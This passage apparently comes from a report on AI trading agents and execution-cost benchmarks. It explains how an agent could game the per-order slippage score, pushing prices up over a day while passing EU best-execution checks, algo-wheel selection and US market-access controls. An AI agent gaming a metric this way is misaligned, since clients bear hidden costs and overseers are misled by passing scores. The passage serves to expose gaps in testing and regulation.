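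Random assignment can therefore favor the wrong policy if the experiment measures the wrong outcome. Suppose the five-day fund tosses a coin each morning to choose between policies A and B from the illustration. It will correctly find that A costs 13 bp a day and B costs 12 bp, and it will choose B, even though the true cost is 33 bp for A and 40 bp for B. To find the true costs, the fund has to assign a whole week's purchases to one policy and measure every trade from Monday's arrival price. With a daily volatility of 2%, detecting the 7 bp difference takes about 10,900 weekly purchases for each policy, which a large broker might manage but a single fund could not.

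Some investors already automate the choice between brokers with "algo wheels", which Eisler and Muhle-Karbe describe as dividing orders among brokers to lower costs and to learn more about each broker's performance. A wheel that favours low slippage also optimises the benchmark, so it would send more orders to a broker that used policy B, even if that broker had never trained an agent.

### What regulators require

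ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, notes that EU law requires investment firms to take "all sufficient steps" to get the best possible result for their clients. The *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) on order execution policies specifies how firms must check whether they do this. The European Commission adopted it in April 2026, and it applies 18 months after it enters into force, so not before late 2027.

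Firms will have to compare the prices of client orders with reference data on market prices. For each class of financial instrument, they must set in advance how far prices may deviate and how much of the volume must meet the reference values. They must also review their execution policy at least once a year and describe how any automatic system for choosing trading venues works.

These checks cover some costs that the usual slippage score leaves out, such as fees, and the yearly review also covers changes in the likelihood of execution, which the score omits too. But if a firm compares each child order with the market price at that moment, an agent could push the price up by 50 cents over a day and still pass. Neither the monitoring rules nor the yearly review requires firms to measure prices after an order ends or to add up a client's costs over several orders.

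US brokers have long had a comparable duty under Rule 5310 of FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. They must use reasonable diligence to get a price as favourable as possible under prevailing market conditions, which include any impact the broker has already caused.

Rules for trading algorithms, such as the EU testing standards that Cartea and colleagues cite, are meant mainly to prevent harm to the market. In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset limits. These controls might stop an agent that floods the market with orders, but they would not stop policy B, because each of its orders is lawful and of ordinary size.
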